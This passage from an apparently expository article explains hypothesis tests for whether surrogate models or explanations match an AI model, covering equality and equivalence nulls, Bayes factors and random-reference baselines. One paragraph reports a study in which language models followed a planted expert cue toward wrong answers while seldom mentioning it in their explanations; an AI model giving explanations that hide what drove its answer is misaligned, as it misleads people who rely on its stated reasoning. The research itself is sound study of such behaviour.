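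ψ = E(Y²) − E((Y − μ)²) = μ²

and H0 is ψ = 0. If A is the mean of the training data and B the mean of the test data, the estimate of ψ is 2AB − A².

When μ is not 0, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the error multiplied by √n has a stable normal distribution on which to base a test. When μ is 0, as it is under H0, A and B are both of order 1/√n, so the estimate is of order 1/n and shrinks to 0 even when multiplied by √n. A test must be based on the distribution under H0, so it cannot use this normal distribution.

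Earlier remedies each had a drawback. Some researchers scored the two models on separate halves of the test data, which restores the variance but wastes data. Others added random noise to the differences, with no firm rule for how much, or deliberately enlarged the standard error. Chen and colleagues let the two test subsets overlap. With 1,000 test cases and an overlap of one half, each model gets 667 cases, 333 of them shared. Under H0 the shared cases cancel, leaving two independent samples of 333 whose means are normally distributed. Under HA the shared cases help reveal the difference, so the test has more power than one with separate halves.

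A tester who can run f and g on the same queries should count how often their outputs disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of queries, the probability of seeing no disagreements in n independent queries is exactly (1 − d)^n, so the test needs no normal approximation. A single disagreement is enough to show that f and g are not equal. Scoring them on separate queries would lose this direct comparison and test only whether they perform equally well.

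### Models with random outputs

When a language model samples its answers, a single mismatch no longer refutes equality, so the tester again has to accept some risk of a Type I error.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who pay a company to run a language model and want to know whether they are getting the advertised one. The company may have compressed the model to save money, or swapped it for another. The customer compares responses from the company with responses from a trusted copy. Neither model is a readable surrogate, but the hypotheses would be the same for a surrogate that produced random responses. If P(y|x) and Q(y|x) are the probabilities of response y to prompt x under the trusted copy and the company's service, then:

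- H0: P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x in the test and every response y
- HA: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) for some prompt and response

The test has four steps:

1. Collect several responses to each prompt from both sources.
2. Score the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Add the average similarity within the first source to the average similarity within the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between the sources. The result is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is 0 if P = Q.
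4. Shuffle the responses between the sources many times, recalculating the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models.

This test can't detect every difference, even with unlimited data. Suppose one model answers AA or BB and another answers AB or BA, each with equal probability. The two models never give the same answer, but the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 because two answers match in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity score can't separate all distributions. They chose it because scores that can do so need far more data.

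The test also has little power with small samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on compressed versions of smaller models and found a power below 0.2 and usually near 0.05, the rate at which a test at the 0.05 level rejects equality when the models are equal. Later methods get more information from each query. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each response from the company with many from a local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models are equal, the company's response is equally likely to have any rank among them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely, because a slight change to the model can break the tie. This makes the test about 30 times cheaper than existing methods. *Is Your LLM Relay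 Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests equality on each prompt separately and then combines the p-values, since a dishonest seller may recognise some of the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

A more powerful test also rejects equality more often for models that nobody would call different. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a language model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then repeated the question with "R.A. Fisher". Across 168,700 responses to each version, the model said yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them, and the p-value was practically 0. They call such a result statistically significant but not operationally significant. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* likewise reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different software.

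Several of these researchers responded by widening the null. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services, their null was that the service matched the published model at either full or half numerical precision. They rejected it only if both comparisons gave a p-value below 0.01, which happened for eleven services. One of the eleven was about as far from the model it advertised as that model was from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Acharyya and colleagues' null covers a set of harmless rewordings, and they reject it only if the answers under the new wording differ from those under every rewording in a sample from the set.

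*API-TAIL* (2026) shows how much power a test can lose when the null is widened. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as penalties for repetition or a default instruction, and usually don't disclose them, so the null is that some legitimate combination of settings explains the responses. When thresholds were set for that null and one request in ten went to a cheaper model, both the MMD test and the rank test had zero power at 200 requests.

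Honest settings shift all the responses together, while a substitute model produces scattered responses to which the advertised model assigns very low probability. The new method therefore adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the outliers. It detected the 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each of the 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. Its power was still zero in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

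*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) scores two models' responses for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and tests whether the scores have the same distribution, either exactly or within a chosen tolerance. The test works like a series of bets that the scores differ. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and the test rejects H0 if the money ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 units for α = 0.05. The tester can check after every batch and stop at any time without raising the Type I error rate above α. The exact version detected even the least altered models almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. The version with a tolerance is for uses where the exact one may be too sensitive.

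### Can a Bayes factor support equality?

A Bayesian can reply that failing to find a difference is uninformative only for people who rely on p-values. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it can favour H0 as well as count against it. The idea of giving a general law such as d = 0 its own prior probability goes back to articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit the biologist Haldane with an important further step in 1932, when he combined a lump of probability on one exact value with a smooth distribution over the others.

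Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, set up the problem for laws like "all ravens are black", and the bank's claim that f and g always agree has the same form. After n agreements and no disagreements, the data have probability 1 under H0. Under HA their probability is the average of (1 − d)^n over the prior p(d), which describes how large d is likely to be if it isn't 0:

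Bayes factor for H0 = 1 / ∫ (1 − d)^n p(d) dd, with d running from 0 to 1

If p(d) is uniform, the integral is 1/(n + 1) and the Bayes factor is n + 1. If p(d) is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, with density 99(1 − d)^98 and a mean of 1%, the integral is 99/(n + 99) and the Bayes factor is (n + 99)/99.

| Agreements, with no disagreement | Bayes factor, uniform prior | Bayes factor, Beta(1, 99) prior |
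|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 301 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 102 |

The same 300 agreements look like overwhelming evidence for equality with one prior and weak evidence with the other. The uniform prior is hard to defend here because it gives a 50% chance that g disagrees with f on more than half of all applications. That is worse than tossing a coin, and nobody expects it of a surrogate built to imitate f. A large Bayes factor against such a prior mainly shows that g isn't terrible. The Beta(1, 99) prior describes a typical decent surrogate, and telling such a surrogate apart from a perfect one takes thousands of agreements.

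The posterior probability of H0 also depends on its prior probability. Suppose someone persuaded by Rudin gives exact equality a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, 10,000 straight agreements raise that probability to only about 9%.

Cross-validation, which scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts each observation from the rest, does worse. Gronau and Wagenmakers calculate that the support it gives a general law levels off as confirming cases accumulate. With either prior in the table, its equivalent of a Bayes factor never exceeds e (about 2.7).

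A single disagreement reduces the Bayes factor for H0 to 0, whatever the prior. Navarro objected to this result because a law that fails once in a very long run of successes is still much closer to the truth than a hypothesis under which every rate is equally likely. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) reply in *Rejoinder* that one black swan does refute "all swans are white". They suggest that people who still favour the law after seeing one have replaced it, without saying so, with "almost all swans are white", which is a separate hypothesis with its own prior.

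They are right about the logic, but for surrogates Navarro's point matters more. Most people who use the bank's list would be content if it almost always agreed with the model, and comparing d = 0 with d > 0 doesn't tell them whether it does. The Bayes factor improves on the p-value by quantifying the support for equality, but that doesn't make exact equality the right claim to test.

### When the aim is to refute

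The equality null suits someone who wants to prove a surrogate wrong. For example, a bank might decline a loan to a customer who has missed no payments, spends 20% of her income on debt and has held her job for six years. Under the list's rules she should have been approved, so her one application proves that the list is not a complete account of f. She doesn't need a sample size, a margin or an estimate of d. She also doesn't have to draw applications at random, and can search wherever she expects f and g to disagree. A counterexample that no real applicant could produce is weaker, because it shows only that f and g differ somewhere, and d could still be 0.

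Taking equality as the null hypothesis also suits cases where equality is a realistic expectation. Richter and colleagues describe a regulator that has certified a model and may want to forbid any change to it. If the bank rewrites f in another programming language, the new program should make the same decision every time, and a single difference points to a bug. A perfect copy passes however many queries are used, so using many does not unfairly reject a good copy. A bug that affects one application in a thousand has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of going undetected in 10,000 random queries.

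## Taking a difference as the null hypothesis, with a margin

A bank that wants to show that its list is right needs a test in which agreement counts as evidence. When equality is the null hypothesis, even 10,000 straight agreements only fail to reject it. The claim that the bank hopes to establish should therefore be the alternative, and the obvious way to arrange that is to swap the two hypotheses:

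- H0: f and g are different functions, so d > 0.
- HA: f and g are the same function, so d = 0.

Someone who replaces part of a neural network with a simple function can write the same pair of hypotheses in terms of loss. H0 is that the original and altered networks have different average losses, and HA is that their average losses are equal. Both versions put the burden of proof on the person who claims equality, but no sample of queries can test either of them.

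### Why inequality alone can't be the null

Suppose a tester draws n queries from P and counts k disagreements. Any rule for rejecting H0 amounts to a number r(k) for each possible count, the probability of rejecting H0 after k disagreements. Usually r(k) is 0 or 1, though a tester could toss a coin in borderline cases. If the true disagreement rate is d, the probability of rejecting H0 is

R(d) = Σ r(k) · C(n, k) · d^k · (1 − d)^(n − k)

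where the sum runs over k from 0 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. The proof goes like this:

1. R(d) is a polynomial in d, so it has no jumps.
2. A test at level α must keep R(d) at or below α for every d above 0, because H0 is true for all of them.
3. As d shrinks towards 0, R(d) approaches R(0), so R(0) can't exceed α either.

But R(0) is the test's power when f and g are equal. With α at 0.05, a perfect surrogate has at most a 5% chance of passing, which is no better than if the tester ignored the queries and rejected H0 at random 5% of the time.

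Suppose the bank's list disagrees with f on one application in ten million. It will match f on all of 10,000 random applications with probability 0.999. A tester who declares f and g equal after 10,000 agreements will therefore be wrong about this list 99.9% of the time. Running more queries doesn't solve the problem, because there is always a smaller disagreement rate that the tester would probably miss.

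Looking at more than the number of disagreements doesn't help either, because when a sample contains none, every output in it is the same as it would have been if f and g were equal. The version about losses fails for the same reason. The probability of rejecting H0 changes smoothly with the difference in average loss, so it can't be low for every tiny difference and high when there is no difference.

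The proof requires that d can be arbitrarily close to 0. If the bank's form allowed only 1,000 different applications, all equally common, then d would be either 0 or at least 0.001, and 2,995 agreements would be enough to reject H0 at the 0.05 level. Here the form determines the smallest nonzero difference, but in most problems the tester has to choose one.

### An exact test for yes-or-no outputs

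The tester supplies it as the margin ε, the smallest disagreement rate that would matter:

- H0: d ≥ ε
- HA: d < ε

The test now has to keep R(d), the probability of rejecting H0, at or below α only when d is at least ε. As d falls from ε to 0, R(d) can rise from α to 1.

For the bank's list, the test statistic is again k, but now a small count leads to rejecting H0. The tester rejects H0 if k is no more than a cut-off c, the largest whole number for which

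Pr( k ≤ c when d = ε ) ≤ α

Checking d = ε is enough because a higher disagreement rate makes a small count less likely. The binomial distribution gives the probabilities exactly, without a normal approximation.

Suppose the bank chooses ε = 1% and α = 0.05. A list with a disagreement rate of exactly 1% matches f on all n applications with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. The bank can therefore reject H0 if the list matches f on all 299 applications. To allow one disagreement, it needs 473 applications, and to allow two, it needs 628.

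With 1,000 applications, the cut-off is four. A list with d = 1% gets four or fewer disagreements with probability 0.029. Allowing a fifth would raise that to 0.066, which is too high. This table gives the probability of rejecting H0 for different values of d:

| True disagreement rate | 299 queries, none may disagree | 1,000 queries, up to 4 may disagree | 10,000 queries, up to 83 may disagree |
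|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2% | 0.55 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.44 | above 0.999 |
| 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 1% (H0 true) | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.046 |

The last row shows the Type I error rate, which is now the risk of accepting a list that is wrong too often. The other rows show power. A list with d = 0.2% is well within the margin but has only a slightly better than even chance of passing with 299 queries, because a single disagreement makes it fail. With 1,000 queries, its chance is 95%. More data help a good surrogate pass, unlike under the equality null.

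Stopping early also doesn't help the bank. Fifty agreements in a row give a p-value of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, which is far too high to reject H0.

A list can fail the test even when d is below the margin. Five disagreements in 1,000 queries are one too many to pass, although they put the best estimate of d at 0.5%, half the margin. The bank can address this by planning a larger test. A test with 80% power needs about 2,000 queries if d is 0.5% and about 14,000 if d is 0.8%.

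The bank has to fix the number of queries before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299, finds one disagreement, and decides to go on to 473, where one disagreement would be acceptable. Each test alone has an error rate just under 5%, but a list with d = 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its total chance to 7.6%. Testing many lists can raise the chance of a false pass even more. If the bank tests 20 lists that all have d = 1%, each on its own 299 applications, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the bank uses queries to pick the best list, it needs new queries to test that list.

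### Two one-sided tests for numerical outputs

Numerical outputs nearly always differ a little, so counting disagreements doesn't help. The standard equivalence test for averages comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs about the same amount of the generic as of the original. Schuirmann published the test, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", in 1987. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies it to machine learning.

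Let Δ be the average of f(X) − g(X) under P. The hypotheses are

- H0: |Δ| ≥ ε
- HA: |Δ| < ε

H0 covers two separate possibilities, that Δ is at most −ε and that it is at least ε. TOST tests each of them. If D is the average difference in the sample and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

T₋ = (D + ε) / SE and T₊ = (D − ε) / SE

In a large sample with α = 0.05, the tester rejects H0 if T₋ is above 1.645 and T₊ is below −1.645. The p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. The tester needs no correction for running two tests, because Δ can't be below −ε and above ε at once. Whichever of these is true, the test against it has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

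A confidence interval gives the same decision. T₋ is above 1.645 exactly when D − 1.645 × SE is above −ε, and T₊ is below −1.645 exactly when D + 1.645 × SE is below ε. These two bounds are the ends of the 90% confidence interval for Δ, so TOST at the 0.05 level rejects H0 exactly when that interval lies entirely between −ε and ε. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests is run at the 5% level.

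Suppose a clinical model outputs log-odds, and the margin for its surrogate is ε = 0.1, which is enough to move a predicted risk from 50% to 52.5%. On 400 patients, f − g has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02. Then T₋ = 6 and T₊ = −4. The 90% interval runs from −0.013 to 0.053, well within ±0.1, so the surrogate passes.

The surrogate shouldn't pass, because a standard deviation of 0.4 means that it is typically off by several times the margin for an individual patient. It passes because it is too high for some patients and too low for others, and these errors cancel in the average. TOST on the average difference therefore shows that g isn't biased relative to f, but doesn't show that g is close to f for individual patients.

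To test closeness, the tester should average the absolute differences |f(X) − g(X)|, which estimates the L1 distance. This distance can't be negative, so a single one-sided test is enough. It rejects H0 if the average plus 1.645 standard errors is below ε. If the differences in the example follow a normal distribution, their average absolute value is about 0.32, and adding 1.645 standard errors brings it to 0.34. That is more than three times the margin, so the surrogate fails this test.

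These formulas assume that averages are approximately normal, which is risky when a surrogate is exactly right for most inputs and badly wrong for a few that the sample may miss. If the outputs are probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any distribution. The tester adds √( ln(20) / (2n) ) to the average absolute difference instead of 1.645 standard errors. This term is 0.039 for 1,000 queries and 0.012 for 10,000, so very small margins require a large number of queries.

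Rank-based tests also avoid assuming normality. Wei, Chen and Stinis (2025), in *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks*, use the Wilcoxon version of TOST to compare neural networks that solve differential equations. They test whether the networks are equivalent in accuracy, rather than whether they produce the same solutions.

### Comparing whole curves from noisy data

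In the tests so far, the tester could run f and g on the same input and see the exact difference. Researchers in a drug trial can't do this, because they have only noisy responses from patients at a handful of doses. They have to estimate the dose-response curve before they can compare it with another curve.

Drug regulators traditionally compare curves of a drug's concentration in the blood over time using two summaries, the area under the curve and its peak. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, point out that two very different curves can have similar values of both, so they test the distance between the curves instead, again with H0: distance ≥ ε.

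Their first distance is the squared L2 distance, the integral of the squared gap between the curves. The researcher fits a curve to each group by least squares, computes the distance between the fitted curves, and rejects H0 if

estimated distance < ε − 1.645 × σ/√n

where σ/√n is the standard error of the estimated distance and n is the total number of observations. For example, with ε = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.03, the estimated distance has to be below about 0.05. As the sample grows, the probability of rejecting H0 tends to 1 if the true distance is below ε, to 0.05 if it equals ε, and to 0 if it is above ε.

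The maximum distance is harder. The error in its estimate depends on where the true curves are farthest apart, and nobody knows where that is. Dette and colleagues therefore find the cut-off by simulation. Möllenhoff, Bretz and Dette (2019), in *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters*, set out a version of the procedure in steps, which in outline are these:

1. Fit both curves to the data and find the largest gap between them.
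2. If this gap is below ε, fit the curves again under the constraint that the largest gap is exactly ε. Otherwise keep the original fits.
3. Simulate new data from these fits, with as much random noise as the real data have.
4. Fit curves to the simulated data and record their largest gap.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and reject H0 if the gap in the real data is smaller than 95% of the simulated gaps.

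Step 2 makes this an equivalence test. The Type I error rate depends on how often a small gap appears when H0 is true, so the simulated data have to come from curves ε apart. Simulating from the best fits would instead show how much the gap varies around its estimated value.

An older method draws a confidence band around the difference between the two curves and rejects H0 if the whole band stays within ε of zero. Dette and colleagues found this method very conservative. It wrongly rejects H0 much less often than α allows, so it misses many pairs of curves that are equivalent. Möllenhoff and colleagues gain further power when the curves share parameters. In one of their examples, some patients take a weight-loss drug once a day and others twice a day, and the response to a placebo should be the same for both groups. Estimating that response once, from both groups together, leaves fewer parameters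 to estimate.

Bastian, Dette and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing regression curves*, think the maximum is often too strict, because two curves that nearly coincide elsewhere fail the test if they separate in one small region. They test the area between the curves, the L1 distance, instead. The mathematics is awkward wherever the curves coincide, because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Their simulation-based test has a guarantee only if the set where the curves coincide has zero length, as when they meet only at isolated points. Another of their tests also works when the curves coincide over an interval, but it requires first estimating where they coincide, which is difficult with a small sample.

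This limitation matters for surrogates because a good one may equal the model exactly over most of the input range. However, testers rarely need these methods. When f is deterministic and open to queries, they can compute f(x) − g(x) for each query and average the results without fitting curves. The curve tests suit cases where f's outputs are noisy, or where the only data are old records of f's outputs. They also assume that each curve follows a formula with a few unknown numbers. The formula determines the curve between the data points, so testers can draw a conclusion about the maximum from a limited sample, but no such formula is available for a large neural network.

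### Choosing the margin

The margin ε cannot be calculated, because it depends on how much error people can accept. Drug testing has a convention, and Dette and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that two products are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their exposures lies between 80% and 125%. Surrogates have no such convention, and recent studies of AI models have chosen their margins in quite different ways.

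In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tests whether a nonlinear probe scores higher than a simpler linear one, using a margin of 0.03. A probe is a small model that reads information from a neural network's internal activations. The probes here try to predict where a language model will make errors, and they are scored by how well their predictions correlate with the model's actual loss, after adjusting for how confident the model was. Averaged over ten language models, the difference in score was within ±0.03, and TOST rejected the null hypothesis that it was larger.

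A probe can read any of a model's layers, and switching between the best three changed the score by less than 0.015. Carmichael doubled that figure to get the margin of 0.03. A margin set this way reflects how finely the scores can be measured, rather than how much lost accuracy would matter to someone who relies on the probe.

The conclusion is also limited because both kinds of probe used the same training settings. When Carmichael tuned the settings for the nonlinear probe, that probe beat the linear one by more than 0.03 in 8 of 11 comparisons. Like Wei and colleagues' test, this one compares only performance.

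Knopov and Shvai's main example uses a margin of 0.01 on the AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An earlier study had compared two ways of training an image model and found AUROCs within 0.006 of each other, but TOST gave a p-value of 0.33. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the study, with only two training runs per method, had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal.

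Their unit of data is a training run, because each run produces a different model. To compare one fixed f with one fixed g, a tester needs many queries but not many runs. Testing the claim that a method for building surrogates always produces good ones does require many runs, and a million queries to one of its surrogates can't replace them.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, declines to choose a margin at all. The study altered the internal activations of language models, then asked the models whether anything had changed. It compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing had changed. In 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, barely different from chance. Ferrara then turned TOST around and looked for the smallest margin at which it would still reject H0:

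smallest margin = (estimated AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × SE

The result was 0.11 percentage points. A margin of 0.10 points was slightly too small, with a p-value of 0.081.

These data also reject exact equality with chance. On another measure of discrimination, which is 0 at chance, the 95% interval ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062. With so many trials, a test of equality would have detected an ability that Ferrara considers useless, since an AUROC of 0.501 means ranking only one more pair in every thousand correctly than chance would. The equivalence test puts an upper bound on that ability.

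Ferrara still has to decide whether 0.11 points is small, and uses this argument about usefulness to do so. The limit also accounts only for sampling error. Ferrara left out pairs that contained unreadable model answers. Counting those answers as "no evidence of a change" would have moved the estimate on the second measure from 0.0039 to −0.1217, far outside the interval. When a margin is this tight, small scoring decisions can matter more than the number of trials.

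The best basis for ε in the case of the bank's list is the harm that a disagreement does. If the bank handles 20,000 applications a year, a 1% disagreement rate means that the list is wrong on 200 of them. A regulator who would tolerate 20 errors should set ε at 0.1%, which would require at least 2,995 queries. The regulator might also want a stricter margin for applicants whom f declines, since they are the ones who receive a reason.

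The margin also has to be smaller than the disagreement rate of a useless surrogate. Suppose a fraud detector flags 0.5% of payments. A surrogate that never flags anything explains nothing about the detector, but disagrees with it on only 0.5% of payments. With ε at 1% and 10,000 queries, this surrogate passes the test almost every time. One solution is to set ε well below the rate of the rarer output. Another is to run a separate test on the payments that the detector flags, where this surrogate always disagrees with the detector.

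### Low power, and the case for reporting a bound

Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, agree that anyone who wants to show similarity should take a difference as the null, but they doubt that the resulting tests are much use in practice. They discuss tests of the assumptions behind statistical studies. For example, a researcher may estimate a new policy's effect by comparing a region that adopted it with one that didn't, assuming that the two followed the same trend beforehand. Most researchers check this assumption with an equality test and proceed if they find no significant difference.

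An equivalence test is more honest, but it often has too little power. Suppose a study has a 75% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size. Bilinski and Hatfield show that, with the same amount of data, an equivalence test has about a 75% chance of ruling out a difference in trends of that size, even if the true difference is zero. A difference half as large could still account for half of the apparent effect, and the chance of ruling that out is only 31%. The formula behind these figures is

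power = Φ( (ε − true difference) / SE − 1.645 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε at 2.32 standard errors and a true difference of zero, the power is Φ(0.67), or 75%. Halving ε gives Φ(−0.49), or 31%. Power also falls when the true difference is above zero, even if it is too small to matter. And a researcher who needs both the equivalence test and the main test to succeed, each with 75% power, has only about a 56% chance if the two are independent.

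The same thing happens with the bank's list. If d is 0.2%, a test with 1,000 queries and ε = 1% has 95% power. Tightening ε to 0.5% lowers the cut-off from four disagreements to one, and the power drops to 41%.

But the bank, unlike a policy researcher, can collect more data. Running 4,000 queries instead brings the power back to 94%. Bilinski and Hatfield's objection is serious wherever data are scarce, including in comparisons between training methods, where each run is expensive. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can query thousands of times, unless each query costs money or d is so close to ε that even a large sample can't separate them.

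They suggest sensitivity analysis as an alternative to testing, which means working out how the study's conclusion would change if the assumption were wrong by various amounts. For a surrogate, one would ask what would follow from disagreement rates of 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and then check which of these rates are consistent with the data.

An upper confidence bound on d answers the second part. The 95% upper bound U is the disagreement rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 5%. Rates above U would make such a low count even less likely. These are the bounds for 1,000 queries:

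| Disagreements | Observed rate | 95% upper bound on d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 1.94% |

The bound U determines the result of the equivalence test at any margin ε on the same data, because the binomial test rejects H0: d ≥ ε exactly when U is below ε. At ε = 1%, the list passes with four disagreements and fails with five, as before. A reader who is told only that the list failed can't tell whether it had 5 disagreements or 500, or whether it would have passed at a margin of 2%. Knowing that U is 1.05% answers both questions.

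When there are no disagreements, U is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Ferrara uses it for a model that was trained to report changes to its activations and got all 100 test pairs right. Resampling the data gives an interval of zero width, but by the rule of three the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%.

Reporting U also makes the choice of margin matter somewhat less. If a bank computes U = 0.91% and then announces a margin of 1%, its claim that d is below 1% is no more likely to be false than if it had chosen the margin first. Either way, the method produces a false claim at most 5% of the time. But the bank loses any independent judgement that 1% is small enough, since it could have called 5% small if its list had given a U just below 5%.

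A regulator who must approve or reject the list still needs a verdict, which requires setting ε before the test. Knopov and Shvai recommend publishing the confidence interval with the margin, so that readers can see how much the decision depends on the margin. The bank, for example, might report 4 disagreements in 1,000 random applications, an upper bound of 0.91%, and the regulator's margin of 1%. At 20,000 applications a year, that bound allows up to about 180 disagreements, and the regulator may reasonably want to know which applicants they affect.

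## Taking random functions or random networks as the null

An equivalence test needs a margin, and for many explanations nobody knows what a sensible margin would be. If a probe reads the sentiment of film reviews from a network's activations with 75% accuracy, is that good? Researchers often answer such questions by working out what score they would get by chance. The hypotheses are then:

- H0: g's score is an ordinary draw from the scores that random explanations get.
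- HA: g's score is higher than random explanations tend to get.

The tester can produce the random scores by keeping the model f fixed and replacing g with random functions, or by keeping the explanation method fixed and running it on networks with random weights.

### Random rivals for the same model

For the bank's list, a tester could have a computer write 999 random lists of three rules, each with a random fact from the application form, a random cut-off and a random decision. The tester then runs these lists and g on the same applications and calculates

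p = (1 + number of random lists with fidelity at least as high as g's) / (999 + 1)

Suppose f approves half of all applicants, the random lists match it on 35% to 65% of them, and g matches it on 70%. No random list does as well as g, so p is 0.001 and the tester rejects H0. But g still disagrees with f on 30% of applicants. In the equivalence test with 299 queries and a margin of 1%, g would disagree with f about 90 times, and a single disagreement is enough to fail.

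Rejecting a random null shows only that g has captured something about f, which is expected because g was built to imitate f. Like the null of exact equality, this null is usually false before the test begins.

Weak rivals make the null even easier to reject. If the rivals' decisions are coin tosses, g passes at the 0.05 level with 527 matches in 1,000 applications. With 10,000 applications, 5,083 matches are enough, so a surrogate that matches f 51% of the time will pass more often than not. Random lists are a harder test because g has to beat nearly all of them, and more queries only measure each list's fidelity more precisely. But even random lists can have lower fidelity than a trivial rule such as "approve everyone", which has a fidelity of 70% if f approves 70% of applicants.

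The same kind of test works for a claim about one part of a network. Suppose a researcher thinks that part A of a loan-scoring network computes the ratio of debt to income. She replaces A's output with the actual ratio and finds that the network's final output changes by 0.05 on average. A small change supports her claim, but to know whether 0.05 is small she needs a reference, and there are two obvious ones:

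| Random rivals | Rivals with a change of 0.05 or less | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 99 other functions, each put in part A | 0 | 0.01 |
| The debt ratio, put in each of 99 other parts | 59 | 0.60 |

The verdicts are opposite because comparing functions tests whether A computes the debt ratio rather than something else, while comparing parts tests whether A is a better place for the ratio than the rest of the network. Other parts may compute the ratio as well as A does, or they may matter so little that she could put anything in them without much effect. She has to decide which question she is asking before she sees the results, or she could report whichever reference favours her claim.

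She also has to choose the 99 functions, since nobody can sample evenly from all possible functions. The debt ratio will easily beat random noise, but it might not beat the ratio of debt to income after tax.

### Weaker and stronger references

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned it in their explanations. To test whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue anyway, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's activations that encoded which option the expert had named, erased it, and measured how much the probabilities for the explanation's next word changed.

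In all three repeats of the strongest case, erasing this direction had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with the same typical geometry. A researcher who made only that comparison would have reported a discovery, but Eftekharizadeh also ran the whole fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, and the resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The study's rule, fixed in advance, required that share to be clearly below 50%. Eftekharizadeh therefore concluded that the model's use of the cue was "not established", which is weaker than saying that the model didn't use it.

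Scrambled labels would also make a better reference for the bank's list. The tester would shuffle f's decisions among the applications, build a new list from the shuffled data with the method that produced g, and repeat this many times. These lists can reflect only how common each decision is. If f approves 70% of applicants, most of them will approve nearly everyone, so g has to do better than a rule that approves everyone.

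*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) uses a series of references to test whether models of biological data place genes that regulate each other close together. The weakest reference shuffles the genes' features, which destroys all the geometry. A stronger one shuffles the regulatory labels only among pairs of genes with similar coexpression. It does this because genes active in the same cells tend to be close together whether or not one regulates the other. Many signals that looked convincing against weak references disappeared when tested against stronger ones.

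Random directions can also score so high that a real direction can hardly exceed them. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a given direction lies within a group of directions that represent moral content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the result with scores for random directions that had the same covariance as the model's activations. In one Qwen model, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.92, which left a real direction almost no room to score higher. The recommended remedy is to rescale every dimension to the same variance.

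Rescaling did not help in another case, where the activations of an OLMo model varied along only about 15 effective dimensions. Directions already known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the test doesn't work at that point in the network. A failure to reject H0 for some other direction is uninformative if the test can't detect a known positive.

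### Running the method on random networks

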